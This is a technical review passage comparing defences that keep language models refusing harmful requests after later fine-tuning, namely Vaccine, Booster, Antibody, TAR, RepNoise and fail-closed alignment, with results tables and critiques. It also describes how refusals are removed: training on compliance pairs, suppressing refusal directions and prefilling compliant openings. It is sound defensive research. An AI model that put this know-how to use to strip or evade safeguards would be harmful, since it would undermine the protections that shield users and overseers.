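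### Stable refusals on the training pairs, unsafe answers elsewhere

In the original tests, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 film reviews, replacing 0% to 20% of them with compliance pairs. The average harmful score was 46.4 with Vaccine and 53.2 with plain refusal training.

Both figures are high partly because the models had not learned to refuse well. The Vaccine model scored 43.8 before any later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on film reviews alone, with no compliance pairs, it scored 42.4 and the plainly trained model scored 48.6, a gap of 6.2 points. With 20% compliance pairs, the gap was 3.4 points. Much of Vaccine's average lead therefore reflects better refusals to begin with, and is little evidence of how well those refusals survive harmful data.

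Huang and colleagues also varied ρ and measured the alignment loss on the refusal pairs at the first and last step of later fine-tuning:

| ρ | Alignment loss, first step | Alignment loss, last step | Harmful score | Accuracy on the customer's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0040 | 0.0437 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| 1 | 0.0047 | 0.0075 | 54.4 | 94.4% |
| 5 | 0.0059 | 0.0071 | 46.2 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.0077 | 0.0089 | 44.2 | 89.0% |

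Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 prevented most of the increase in the alignment loss, but the harmful score did not change. The model kept the refusals it was trained on but gave no fewer unsafe answers to new prompts. Keeping the alignment loss low is evidently not enough, as Guo and colleagues also found when they flattened it. The result also weakens the case that drift causes the damage, because the main evidence for it is that drift, alignment loss and harmful score rise together.

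Larger values of ρ lowered the harmful score but somewhat reduced performance on the customer's task. They may also reduce general ability. Huang and colleagues tested Vaccine again for the Booster paper and found that, before any later fine-tuning, a Gemma-2-9B model solved 9.5% of a set of school mathematics problems after Vaccine, compared with 13.8% after plain refusal training.

### Two later comparisons that disagree

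In the Booster tests, Vaccine had an average harmful score of 28.2, compared with 33.6 for plain refusal training. These averages cover one task, film reviews, at five shares of compliance pairs from 0% to 20%. In the tests of Antibody by Nguyen and colleagues, Vaccine averaged 40.9 and plain refusal training 33.6. These averages cover four tasks, all with 20% compliance pairs, so the matching scores for plain refusal training are a coincidence.

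The two sets of experiments overlap in two conditions, which allow a fairer comparison. Both groups fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples, of which 20% were compliance pairs and the rest came from either the film reviews or the mathematics problems. The harmful scores were:

| Later training task | Plain, Booster tests | Vaccine, Booster tests | Plain, Antibody tests | Vaccine, Antibody tests |
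|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 61.7 | 55.2 | 36.3 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics problems | 40.0 | 24.6 | 23.9 | 23.6 |

On the mathematics problems, Vaccine scored almost the same in both papers. The papers disagree because plain training did far worse in the Booster tests. On the film reviews, both methods had lower, and therefore better, scores in the Antibody tests, but plain training improved so much more that it overtook Vaccine.

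Much of the set-up was the same, including the learning rates, the size of the low-rank adapters, the 20 passes through the data and the roughly 5,000 refusal pairs. But Booster used 10 examples per update in the later fine-tuning and Antibody used 16, so the Booster models went through 2,000 updates and the Antibody models through 1,250. The smaller number of updates may partly explain why the plain model was damaged less in the Antibody experiments.

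The data also differed, because Nguyen and colleagues avoided the overlaps they had criticised in earlier tests. Prompts shared between alignment and evaluation could favour Vaccine in particular, since it stabilises refusals on the prompts it trains on. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference in results.

A third possibility is that the later fine-tuning in the Antibody tests differed between Vaccine and plain training. Nguyen and colleagues describe merging Vaccine's alignment adapter into the model and training a fresh one on the customer's data, but they mention no such step for plain training. They also report that later fine-tuning took 0.16 hours for Vaccine and 0.26 hours for the plain model. In the original Vaccine experiments, using a fresh adapter instead of the old one sometimes raised and sometimes lowered harmful scores, by 1 to 7 points.

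The size of Vaccine's disturbance, ρ, could also matter. Huang and colleagues tried five values for the Booster tests and chose ρ = 5, while Nguyen and colleagues do not report their value. Too small a value would have made Vaccine behave like plain training, but it would not easily explain a score eight points worse. A failure to learn refusals does not explain the score either, because after training on the mathematics problems with no compliance pairs, the Vaccine model scored 1.3 and the plain model 2.1.

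Results on other models are also mixed. With Gemma-2-9B and the film reviews, Vaccine was 19 points better than plain training in the Booster tests, which used 10% compliance pairs, and 11 points worse in the Antibody tests, which used 20%. With Qwen-2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues found almost no difference on average over three tasks (25.5 against 26.5). They ran most of their experiments with three random seeds and kept their data separate, so their doubts deserve more weight than a count of papers would suggest. Vaccine may help under some conditions, but a developer could not rely on it.

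### Fewer layers, or no training at all

T-Vaccine, a 2024 follow-up, disturbs only the layers that matter most for safety. It does this mainly to save memory, and according to the Vaccine paper it allows training on a consumer graphics card such as the RTX 4090. However, the damage could shift to the other layers, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze part of a model. Vulnerability-aware alignment, instead of choosing layers, gives more weight to the vulnerable refusal pairs.

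LoX (low-rank extrapolation) needs no extra training and doesn't disturb the model's internals during training. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as extending the safety subspace of a model that has already been through alignment. It moves the weights further along a few directions associated with safety.

In the two-outcome model, extrapolation might achieve something that more refusal training cannot. Refusal training slows down as the model improves, so it would take about 2,450 units to bring z from 0 to −7.8. If z changed in proportion to the weights, extrapolation could move it from −3.9 to −7.8 in one step. Training on compliance pairs would then take 8.8 units to bring the odds back to even, up from 4.9. This is a modest gain, and real models may not respond in proportion.

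### Several independent ways to refuse

Vaccine pushes activations a limited distance, while Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, remove whole components of them. They note that refusal in ordinary chat models depends heavily on a single direction in the hidden states. When they suppressed that direction in Llama-3-8B, the model gave harmful answers to 92% of harmful prompts, up from 2.5%. They call such a model "fail-open" because the failure of one part leads to compliance. A fail-closed model would keep refusing after a partial failure.

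They train for this in rounds. In each round, an optimiser finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. The program adds it to the directions found earlier and removes all of them from every hidden state while the model processes harmful prompts:

h → h − QQᵀh

Here h is the hidden state, and the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that span all the directions found so far. With those directions removed, the program trains the model on 5,000 refusal pairs. The model can lower the loss only by learning another way to refuse. The process runs for ten rounds in all.

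Such training could easily produce a model that refuses everything. Coalson and Hong therefore include 4,700 harmless prompts, some of which only sound dangerous, and penalise the model for answering them differently from the original model. They leave the directions in place when training on these prompts. The refusals in the training pairs come from the original model, because those written by a different model gave worse results.

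Removing all the earlier directions at once, rather than just the latest, was essential. When Coalson and Hong suppressed all ten directions in the finished Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model trained with one direction removed at a time, it rose to 97%. That model also learned several directions that could cause refusals, but they did not work as backups for one another.

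The ten rounds produced safeguards of unequal strength. In the finished model, the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts, while the last five were barely active. Only three of the ten made the model refuse more than 90% of harmless prompts when added to the hidden states for those prompts. A new search could also still find a weak point. Suppressing a newly identified direction in the finished Llama-3-8B led to harmful answers for 17% of prompts, compared with 93% for the original model.

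Most of the evaluation concerns jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around refusals. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion weights and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. Four other defences left it between 2.1% and 11.1%, though the difference from the best of them was not statistically significant. The fail-closed models answered 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the other defences.

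Coalson and Hong report no test of later fine-tuning, so none of these figures measures how well the refusals survive it. Directions from early rounds did still cause refusals at the end, after many more weight updates, but those updates were themselves training the model to refuse.

In one of two other tests that bear more directly on whether refusals survive fine-tuning, the researchers switched off the neurons that seemed to matter for safety but not for ordinary tasks. Three of the four original models then gave harmful answers at least 85% of the time while losing less than 8% of their accuracy on general tests. The fail-closed models reached that rate only after losing about 19%. This suggests that refusal was spread more widely through the fail-closed models, although switching off selected neurons is not the same as training on compliance pairs.

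The other test started the model's answer with a few compliant words and let it continue. Averaged over the five models, fail-closed training cut the share of harmful answers from 49.6% to 21.7%. But Llama-3-8B, the most resistant of the five to ordinary jailbreaks, still gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time. This is a bad sign for later fine-tuning, because Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning even on benign examples makes compliant openings more likely. If the model starts by complying, extra directions for refusing may not make it refuse.

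Independent directions might not slow down training on compliance pairs either. Suppose refusal in the two-outcome model has k pathways with separate weights, each lowering z by the same amount m. The starting value is −km, so there is k times as much refusal to undo. But the gradient acts on all the pathways at once. If each has sensitivity s₀, the squared sensitivity of the whole model is ks₀², so z also rises k times as fast. The refusals last about as long as they would with one pathway. They would last longer if the pathways were backups that training had to disable one after another. The suppression tests cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both the model keeps refusing when one pathway is suppressed.

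### Protection up to a chosen size

Developers who use these methods have to decide in advance how large a disturbance the refusals should withstand. Vaccine and sharpness-aware training fix a length ρ, and fail-closed alignment fixes a number of rounds. Even solving the training problem perfectly would not guarantee that refusals withstand a disturbance slightly larger than the chosen one. LoX has a similar limit, since it moves the weights a fixed distance and later training can move them back.

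A developer can train with a larger disturbance, but at ρ = 10 Vaccine's accuracy on the customer's task had already fallen by more than five points. Whoever does the later fine-tuning faces no such limit and can keep training. In the Booster tests with 10% compliance pairs, Vaccine's harmful score was 4.5 after training on 500 examples, against 13.6 for plain refusal training. With 2,500 examples, the scores were 73.8 and 75.3, respectively.

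## Training against a simulated harmful update

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing under the disturbance that most weakens its refusals, but harmful fine-tuning may push the model in another direction. A developer who has compliance pairs can use the gradient on them to find the direction in which harmful fine-tuning would first move the weights. During the alignment stage, a program can take a simulated harmful step in that direction, measure the effect, undo the step and adjust the original weights so that the same step would do less damage.

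### What Booster minimises

Huang and colleagues based Booster on a simple comparison. Training on compliance pairs lowers the harmful loss, but when they trained an aligned Llama-2-7B on film reviews alone, the harmful loss rose slightly. They concluded that a defence should slow the fall that compliance pairs cause. Booster looks for weights w that minimise

f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖) ]

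The first term, f(w), is the alignment loss on the refusal pairs, and minimizing it alone would be ordinary refusal training. In the bracket, h(w) is the harmful loss on a set of compliance pairs, and ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖ is its gradient scaled to length one. The second h is the harmful loss after a simulated harmful step, which moves the weights a distance α against that gradient, the direction in which the harmful loss falls fastest. The whole bracket is therefore the amount by which the step reduces the harmful loss. The constant λ sets how much this reduction counts relative to the alignment loss. In the main experiments, α is 0.1 and λ is 5.

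In the two-outcome model with p = 0.02, the harmful loss is 3.91. If a simulated step raises the logit z by 1, the harmful loss falls to 2.95, so the bracket is 0.97. In a model one tenth as sensitive, the same step raises z by only 0.1, so the harmful loss falls to 3.81 and the bracket is 0.10. With λ = 5, the penalty is about 4.8 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Both models refuse equally well, with an alignment loss of 0.02, so ordinary refusal training would give them the same loss.

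For a small α, the bracket is close to α‖∇h(w)‖, the length of the step times the slope. In the two-outcome model this equals α(1 − p)s, where s is the sensitivity of the logit to the weights. Booster thus penalises the size of the gradient that a compliance pair produces. This gradient also shrinks as p approaches one, and only the alignment loss opposes that rise in p.

### Three gradients for each update

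One update of Booster goes as follows:

1. The program computes the gradient of the alignment loss on a batch of ten refusal pairs.
2. It computes the gradient of the harmful loss on a batch of ten compliance pairs.
3. It moves the weights a distance α against the harmful gradient, to a trial point w′, and computes the harmful gradient there on the same ten pairs.
4. It restores the original weights and updates them using all three gradients:

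w ← w − η [ ∇f(w) + λ ( ∇h(w) − ∇h(w′) ) ]

The harmful answers affect this update only through the difference between two gradients. The ∇h(w) term alone would make the harmful answers more probable, as training on compliance pairs does. The ∇h(w′) term has the opposite sign and makes them less probable. Where the harmful loss has the same gradient at w and w′, the two terms cancel and the compliance pairs do not affect the update. Otherwise, the difference pushes the weights towards regions where the harmful gradient is smaller.

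The update leaves out one part of the exact gradient. The trial point w′ depends on w, because changing the weights changes the direction of the simulated step. Including this dependence would require second derivatives of the harmful loss, which take a great deal of computation for a large language model. Huang and colleagues drop them, following earlier work on meta-learning, a family of methods that train a model by taking into account how it will behave after further training.

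The omission should matter little when the simulated step is short. The step always has length α, so a small change in the weights can only rotate it, and rotating a step that already points in the direction of steepest descent hardly changes how far the loss falls. As α decreases, the omitted part shrinks in proportion to α², while the part Booster keeps shrinks only in proportion to α. However, the omitted part is also inversely proportional to the length of the harmful gradient, so it becomes relatively more important as Booster shortens that gradient.

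### Results on Llama-2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested Booster in the film-review setting described earlier, with 1,000 examples in the later fine-tuning:

| Share of compliance pairs | Harmful score, plain refusal training | Harmful score, Booster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 8.3 |
| 15% | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 25.5 |

In the first row, without compliance pairs, the Booster model is no safer than the plain one, so its lead in the other rows comes from losing less safety when those pairs are added. This rules out the explanation that it was safer to begin with, which weakened the original results for Vaccine. Booster's protection does weaken with more compliance pairs. It prevents about three quarters of the unsafe answers at 10% compliance pairs and somewhat less than three fifths at 20%. With 10% compliance pairs but 2,500 examples instead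 of 1,000, the harmful score rises to 50.9, against 75.3 for plain training.

The training curves fit the intended mechanism. During later fine-tuning with 10% compliance pairs, the Booster model's harmful loss started lower than the plain model's but fell more slowly, and after 2,000 updates it was well above the plain model's. In the same setting, Booster also reduced the harmful scores of two other models, from 64.3 to 11.2 for Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5 to 1.6 for Qwen2-7B.

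The Booster model was more accurate than the plain model on the customer's task. After fine-tuning on film reviews with no compliance pairs, it classified 92.9% of reviews correctly, compared with 81.5% for the plain model. Huang and colleagues suspect that plain training overfits the model to refusals, so that it sometimes refuses harmless requests.

The defence's compliance pairs came from the same collection as those in the later fine-tuning, so the simulation may have been unrealistically accurate. Nguyen and colleagues kept the two sets of prompts separate, and Booster kept its advantage, though Vaccine did not. With 20% compliance pairs, Booster scored 14.3 on the film reviews, against 36.3 for plain training, and 9.1 on the mathematics problems, against 23.9. Both groups still drew their harmful data from versions of BeaverTails, so neither result shows how well the simulation carries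 over to other kinds of harmful request.

Both groups also found that Booster barely helped on one task. When the harmless part of the later data consisted of general instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for instruction-following, Booster scored 36.7 against 40.7 in one paper and 36.9 against 39.5 in the other. General instructions may be harder to defend against, as the results for Alpaca suggested. But in this test both groups made 100 passes through 700 examples instead of 20 passes through 1,000, so they trained the model on three and a half times as many examples in total, counting repeats. The experiments cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the longer training.

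Booster slows the alignment stage because it computes three gradients instead of one. The stage took 1.86 hours with Booster and 0.54 hours without it, a little over three times as long, and Booster needed 8.5 GB more memory. Nguyen and colleagues measured a fivefold slowdown. Booster does not slow later fine-tuning.

### How many compliance pairs the simulation needs

The default defence uses 5,000 compliance pairs. Huang and colleagues also tried smaller numbers, again with 10% compliance pairs in the later data:

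| Compliance pairs in the defence | Harmful score after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 10 | 61.0 |
| 20 | 54.0 |
| 50 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 5.0 |
| 5,000 | 4.0 |

The last row appears to repeat the main experiment, where the score was 8.3, so differences of a few points between rows may be due to chance. The drop between 20 and 50 pairs is far too large to be chance. A developer could write 50 pairs by hand.

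Below the threshold, Booster did worse than plain refusal training with no added defence, which scored 33.7. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to an inaccurate simulation. That would explain why Booster didn't help, but not why it made the results worse. With 20 pairs to draw on, each pair would have appeared in about 5,000 of the 10,000 updates. The model may therefore have adapted to those particular answers in a way that did not carry over to others, though the paper does not test this.

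Refusal pairs are harder to cut back on. In a separate experiment with only 500 pairs of alignment data, Booster's harmful score was 26.6. Nguyen and colleagues cut both the refusal pairs and the compliance pairs from 4,972 to 1,000 each, and Booster's average harmful score over three tasks rose from 13.1 to 39.3. They kept the number of passes over the data the same, so the model also received only about a fifth as many updates.

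### Antibody and the flat harmful loss

Booster's stated purpose is to slow the fall of the harmful loss. Antibody, the 2026 defence by Nguyen and colleagues, aims explicitly for a flat region of that loss. Among all the weight settings around which the harmful loss is flat, it looks for the one with the lowest alignment loss. Its measure of sharpness is

S(w) = h(w) − min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(v)

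S(w) is how much lower the harmful loss can get within a distance ρ of the current weights. If it is zero, no move of that length or less makes the harmful answers more probable. Finding the minimum exactly would take too much computation, so the program estimates it by taking one step of length ρ = 0.1 against the harmful gradient. With that estimate, S(w) becomes the bracketed term in Booster, and Nguyen and colleagues note that their update reduces to Booster's if its weight is constant.

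The difference is that Antibody recalculates the weight at every update:

λₜ = max( 0, ξ − (∇S · ∇f) / ‖∇S‖² )

Here ξ is a constant, set to 5, and ∇S · ∇f measures how far the two gradients align. If refusal training already flattens the harmful loss, the fraction is positive and λₜ falls below 5, possibly to zero. If refusal training makes the harmful loss steeper, the fraction is negative and λₜ rises above 5. For example, when ∇f is twice as long as ∇S, λₜ is 3 if they point the same way and 7 if they point in opposite directions. The rule comes from solving a small optimisation problem: finding the update closest to the ordinary refusal gradient that still reduces S by a required amount.

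To check whether the flattening works, Nguyen and colleagues measured the gradients of individual examples just before later fine-tuning. Compliance pairs had larger gradients than the customer's own examples in a model with plain refusal training, but smaller ones after Antibody's alignment stage. The model also refused reliably, so the gradients cannot have been small because it was already likely to comply. This is good evidence that a model can combine a low alignment loss with a fairly flat harmful loss. In the two-outcome model, training on refusal pairs alone does not achieve this unless it happens to lower s.

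### Training the refusal after the harmful step

A third term in Antibody's alignment stage comes closest to the basic idea of training on harmful prompts so that refusals survive. The program takes the simulated harmful step to the trial point w′, and then trains the model to refuse from there:

R(w) = −Σ log p(refusal | harmful prompt; w′)

The prompts are the same as in the compliance pairs, but the target is now one of a set of generic refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request." As in Booster, the program ignores how w′ depends on w, so it computes the gradient at the trial point w′ and applies it to the original weights w. The term has a coefficient of 0.05.

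A simulated step could damage the refusal, for instance by making the model ramble, without making the harmful answer any more likely. The refusal term would capture this damage, but Booster's bracketed term would not, because it depends only on the harmful answer. The refusal term also still provides a gradient when ordinary refusal training provides almost none, because the refusal is less likely after the harmful step than before it.

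In the two-outcome model, R would be the same as sharpness-aware training on the alignment loss. With only two possible answers, the step that makes compliance more likely is the same one that makes refusal less likely, so compliance pairs would add nothing. But real models have many ways of not refusing. The shift that raises the alignment loss fastest might lead to gibberish, and learning to resist it might help little against harmful fine-tuning. Compliance pairs make sure the simulated step leads towards compliance.

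CTRAP, a 2025 method that Nguyen and colleagues compare with their own, uses a different target. It trains the model so that, after a simulated harmful step, it answers ordinary prompts with a meaningless repeated word. Harmful fine-tuning should then ruin the model for every purpose. This might deter an attacker, but a customer whose data accidentally contained compliance pairs would also end up with a useless model.

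### Which part of Antibody does the work

Antibody has one more component, which operates during later fine-tuning. For each example in a batch, the program compares the probability of the target answer with that of a generic refusal:

r = log( p(target answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt) )

It then weights the example in proportion to eʳ, where r is the example's score. While the model is still more likely to refuse harmful prompts than to comply, compliance pairs get low scores and therefore little weight. In a batch of two with scores of 2 and −3, the first example would get 99.3% of the weight. The alignment stage includes the refusal term mainly to support this weighting, by keeping refusals probable after some harmful training.

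Nguyen and colleagues added the components one after another and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 mathematics examples, 20% of which were compliance pairs:

| Components so far | Harmful score | Accuracy on the mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal training | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| Flat harmful loss with adaptive weight | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| Reweighting during later fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8% |
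| Refusal after the simulated harmful step | 1.2 | 15.1% |

The drop from 13.0 to 4.4 comes from reweighting the customer's data. Only a provider who runs the later fine-tuning can do that, so it doesn't protect an open-weight model. The alignment-stage flatness term, which would protect such a model, gives 13.0 by itself. Booster scored 9.1 in the same setting, so the adaptive weight seems to have made the result worse.

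In another experiment in the paper, by contrast, Nguyen and colleagues replaced Booster's constant weight with their adaptive one, and its harmful score fell, for example from 15.9 to 9.0 on a task of sorting news articles. They report that it also fell on the mathematics problems. But Booster with an adaptive weight should be the same method as the one in the second row of the table. Unless the two experiments differed in a way the paper does not mention, the results conflict, and the benefit of the adaptive weight remains uncertain.

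The refusal term appears in the table only on top of the reweighting, so the drop from 4.4 to 1.2 does not show what it would do without that help. A separate experiment added the term to Booster, with ordinary later fine-tuning on the same task:

| Examples in later fine-tuning | Harmful score, Booster | Harmful score, Booster with the refusal term |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
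| 1,500 | 31.8 | 28.9 |
| 2,000 | 39.5 | 41.8 |
| 2,500 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

The term helped a little at 1,000 and 1,500 examples and not at all at 2,000 or more. The program trains the refusal at a distance of only 0.1 from the original weights, and longer fine-tuning may carry the model beyond the region it covers. Nguyen and colleagues reply that they never meant the term to work alone. That is a fair answer for a provider, and with reweighting the term did help on all three tasks they tested, lowering the average harmful score from 3.7 to 1.3. But a developer of open-weight models can use the term only alone, as in this experiment, where it gave a few points of protection for a limited amount of later training.

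### TAR and longer simulated attacks

If one simulated step is too short, a developer can simulate more of them. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this with a method called TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts from a model that already refuses and repeats the following procedure 100 times:

1. The program fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on harmful answers, with a learning rate drawn from three possible values.
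2. At intermediate points along the way, for example every fourth step, it measures a tamper-resistance loss and computes its gradient.
3. It returns to the weights from before the simulated attack and updates them using the average of those gradients.
4. The same update includes a second loss, on ordinary conversations, which penalises the model for predicting them badly or for changing the hidden states it had at the start.

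Using the intermediate points saves a lot of computation, because one attack of 64 steps also supplies examples of shorter attacks. Like Booster, TAR treats the change in the weights during an attack as if it did not depend on the starting weights. This approximation is much cruder over 64 steps than over one, because different starting weights can change every later step.

For refusals, the tamper-resistance loss is direct preference optimisation, a preference loss. It is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same prompt by a wider margin than a reference copy does. Like Antibody's third term, TAR therefore trains the model to refuse after a harmful update, but it uses a longer update and its loss includes the harmful answer as the one to avoid.

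Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to keep a model from relearning hazardous knowledge, where the choice of loss made a great difference. When they trained the model to have a high prediction loss after the attack, the loss rose sharply during the first few simulated steps and then fell. A loss that rewards spreading probability evenly over all possible tokens worked better. They aimed to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value", and the flat stretch lasted longer when the simulated attacks were longer. They acknowledge that the preference loss for refusals does not necessarily produce a flat harmful loss.

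Huang and colleagues had a related problem while developing Booster. When they first tried to maximise the harmful loss after the simulated step, the model collapsed into repeating a single word whatever the prompt. The harmful loss has no upper limit, so training can keep raising it by making the harmful answer less probable, at the expense of everything else the model does. The bracketed term in Booster's loss avoids this because, for a short step, it cannot fall below zero.

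To test TAR on refusals, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without TAR on 541 harmful conversations, using five methods with ten passes each. On average, the TAR model then fulfilled 63.9% of harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, and the ordinary chat model fulfilled 72.5%. Before this fine-tuning, however, the TAR model had fulfilled 31.4% and the ordinary one 14.7%. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of conversational ability, from 8.1 to 6.3.

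Fine-tuning raised the TAR model's rate by 32.5 points instead of 57.8, but much of that difference arose because the TAR model started with a higher rate. A developer who published it would accept twice as many harmful answers before fine-tuning in exchange for a rate less than nine points lower after an attack. Tamirisa and colleagues say that they did not prioritise the rate before fine-tuning, and suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

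### Removing the information instead

RepNoise, which Rosati and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses compliance pairs but does not simulate an update. Huang and colleagues describe it as pushing the model's internal states for harmful text towards random noise. Training reduces a penalty that measures how far the distribution of those states is from a normal distribution. If the states no longer carry the information needed for a harmful answer, later fine-tuning should have little to recover.

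In the Booster tests, RepNoise had almost no effect. With 10% compliance pairs, the harmful score was 32.1, against 33.7 for plain refusal training. The alignment stage took 2.69 hours, longer than Booster's. Huang and colleagues suggest that harmful fine-tuning can reshape the internal states again. Tamirisa and colleagues also found little resistance. After their five attacks, a RepNoise model fulfilled 74.5% of the harmful requests. That model was a version of Llama-2-7B, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3 model.

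### Vaccine and Booster together

Vaccine changes how the program computes the refusal gradient, and Booster adds a difference of harmful gradients. A developer can therefore use both in the same update, which takes a fourth pass through the model. Huang and colleagues tried this in the experiment with only 500 pairs of alignment data. The harmful score, averaged over five sizes of the later training set, was 62.1 for Vaccine, 45.1 for Booster and 41.2 for the combination. The gain over Booster was small but consistent across the five sizes.

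In 2026, *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* tested the combination again. It aligned Llama-2-7B for three passes, then fine-tuned it on 500 compliance pairs and no harmless data. The combined method had the lowest average score from OpenAI's moderation service, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Booster kept the most refusals, at 50%, followed by Vaccine at 30% and the combination at 20%. The paper tentatively suggests that Vaccine's disturbance makes the content safer and Booster's term preserves explicit refusals.

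The data cannot support that division of labour. The evaluation used ten prompts and one run per method, so the refusal rates of 50% and 20% are five refusals and two refusals. A second run of the combination, with identical settings, produced four refusals. The paper says that the difference is not statistically significant.

The weight on Booster's term, λ, is another reason for doubt. The 2026 study set it to 0.001, whereas Huang and colleagues had used 5. In Huang and colleagues' tests, even λ = 0.1 left a harmful score of 25.6, not far below that of plain refusal training. The model labelled as Booster in the 2026 study may therefore have had little more than plain refusal training. Because the study included no undefended model, we cannot tell from its results whether Booster's term had any effect.

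## Which harmful prompts to use, how the refusal is written, and when training on them starts

The defences described so far change how a model is trained on refusal pairs, but developers can also change the pairs themselves. Booster needed only about 50 compliance pairs but did much worse with fewer refusal pairs, which suggests that developers should think as carefully about the refusal data as about the loss. Researchers have varied which harmful prompts they include, how the refusal is written, and whether the model first sees refusals during pretraining or afterwards.

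### Refusal pairs that resemble the later data

The argument for durable refusals started from the premise that the refusal pairs cover the kind of prompt used in later fine-tuning. But Hsiung and colleagues found that refusals usually hold up slightly better when the pairs do not resemble the later data.

They took 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. To compare these pairs with a later training task, they ran both through a chat model without safety training and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer. For every refusal pair, they averaged its cosine similarity to the examples of the task. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They then aligned Llama-2-7B on the 5,000 most similar pairs, 5,000 random pairs, the 5,000 least similar pairs or all 7,774,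 each time together with 52,000 ordinary conversations. The harmful scores were:

| Later training data | Most similar 5,000 | Random 5,000 | Least similar 5,000 | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Alpaca | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 32.3 |
| Dialogue summaries | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 29.7 |
| 100 list-style Alpaca examples | 74.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| 100 compliance pairs | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 | 64.0 |

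The pairs most similar to the later prompts worked worst on three of the four tasks, which counts against the idea that covering those prompts protects the model. The exception was the task made of compliance pairs, where coverage should matter most. That exception did not hold in the four other models that Hsiung and colleagues tested, where the 5,000 least similar pairs beat the most similar ones on that task by 4 to 8 points.

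The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 10.33 points. Llama-2-13B shows a gap of that size after fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, scoring 80.3 when aligned on the most similar pairs and 70.0 when aligned on the least similar. But the 13B models aligned on the least similar pairs were already safer before any later fine-tuning, averaging 10.3 against 16.7 for those aligned on the most similar. Longer-lasting refusals therefore probably account for only about four points of the gap.

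A single layer of a model shows why resemblance could do harm. The layer has weights W and turns an input x into Wx. One training step on a later example with input x₁ changes the weights by −η δ₁x₁ᵀ, where δ₁ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. For a harmful prompt with input x₂, the output then changes by

−η (x₁ · x₂) δ₁

If the two inputs are at right angles, x₁ · x₂ is zero and the step does not affect the output on the harmful prompt. The more alike they are, the larger the change. Whether the change weakens the refusal depends on δ₁, which depends on the answer that the later example teaches. Refusals on prompts that resemble the later data are therefore the most vulnerable. Including those prompts in the alignment stage helps only if that stage also makes the refusals on them insensitive to updates, and selecting data does not do that by itself.

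Similar pairs still protect the model, though they seem to protect it a little less than dissimilar ones. Adding the 2,774 most similar pairs to the 5,000 least similar ones gives the full set, and the model trained on the full set had a lower harmful score on every task in the table. For Llama-2-13B, the score was lower on three of the four tasks. The most and least similar sets share at least 2,226 pairs, which may hide part of the difference between them.

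A developer can select pairs this way only if it knows the later fine-tuning data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a fine-tuning service could keep several aligned models and give each customer the one whose refusal data least resemble the data the customer uploads. Computing the similarities for one task takes five to ten minutes on one graphics card. A developer of open-weight models can't make this comparison, because users don't upload their data to it.

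### Selecting pairs by what they do after a harmful step

In *Pharmacist*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025) tried choosing the least similar pairs, which gave a much worse result than random selection in one of two tests. In that test, they selected 5,000 of 11,604 BeaverTails pairs, aligned Llama-2-7B on them, and fine-tuned it on mathematics problems mixed with 0% to 30% compliance pairs. The average harmful score was 76.7 for the least similar pairs and 65.1 for random ones. When they selected 2,500 pairs from a different collection of 5,018 refusal pairs, the two methods scored about the same, at 29.3 and 29.5.

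The quality of the answers may explain the failure, because in a collection of mixed quality, the pairs least like the later data may be the worst ones. The BeaverTails pairs barely taught the model to refuse. Even when the later data contained no compliance pairs, the model aligned on all 11,604 BeaverTails pairs had a harmful score of 57.5, compared with 2.3 for the model aligned on the other collection. Hsiung and colleagues avoided this problem by having a chat model write every refusal.

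Pharmacist itself gives each refusal pair i a score wᵢ and learns the scores as follows:

1. Starting from a model with 200 steps of refusal training, the program takes one training step on a batch of refusal pairs. Pair i has the weight γᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ).
2. It takes a simulated harmful step on compliance pairs.
3. It computes the gradient v of the alignment loss on a separate set of refusal pairs.
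4. It raises wᵢ if gᵢ · v is above the weighted average for the batch and lowers it otherwise, where gᵢ is the gradient on pair i.
5. It restores the starting model and repeats the procedure with a new batch.

A large gᵢ · v means that training on pair i moves the weights in a direction that would restore refusals after the harmful step. Pharmacist uses a simulated harmful step to select which examples to keep, while Antibody uses one to compute how to change the weights.

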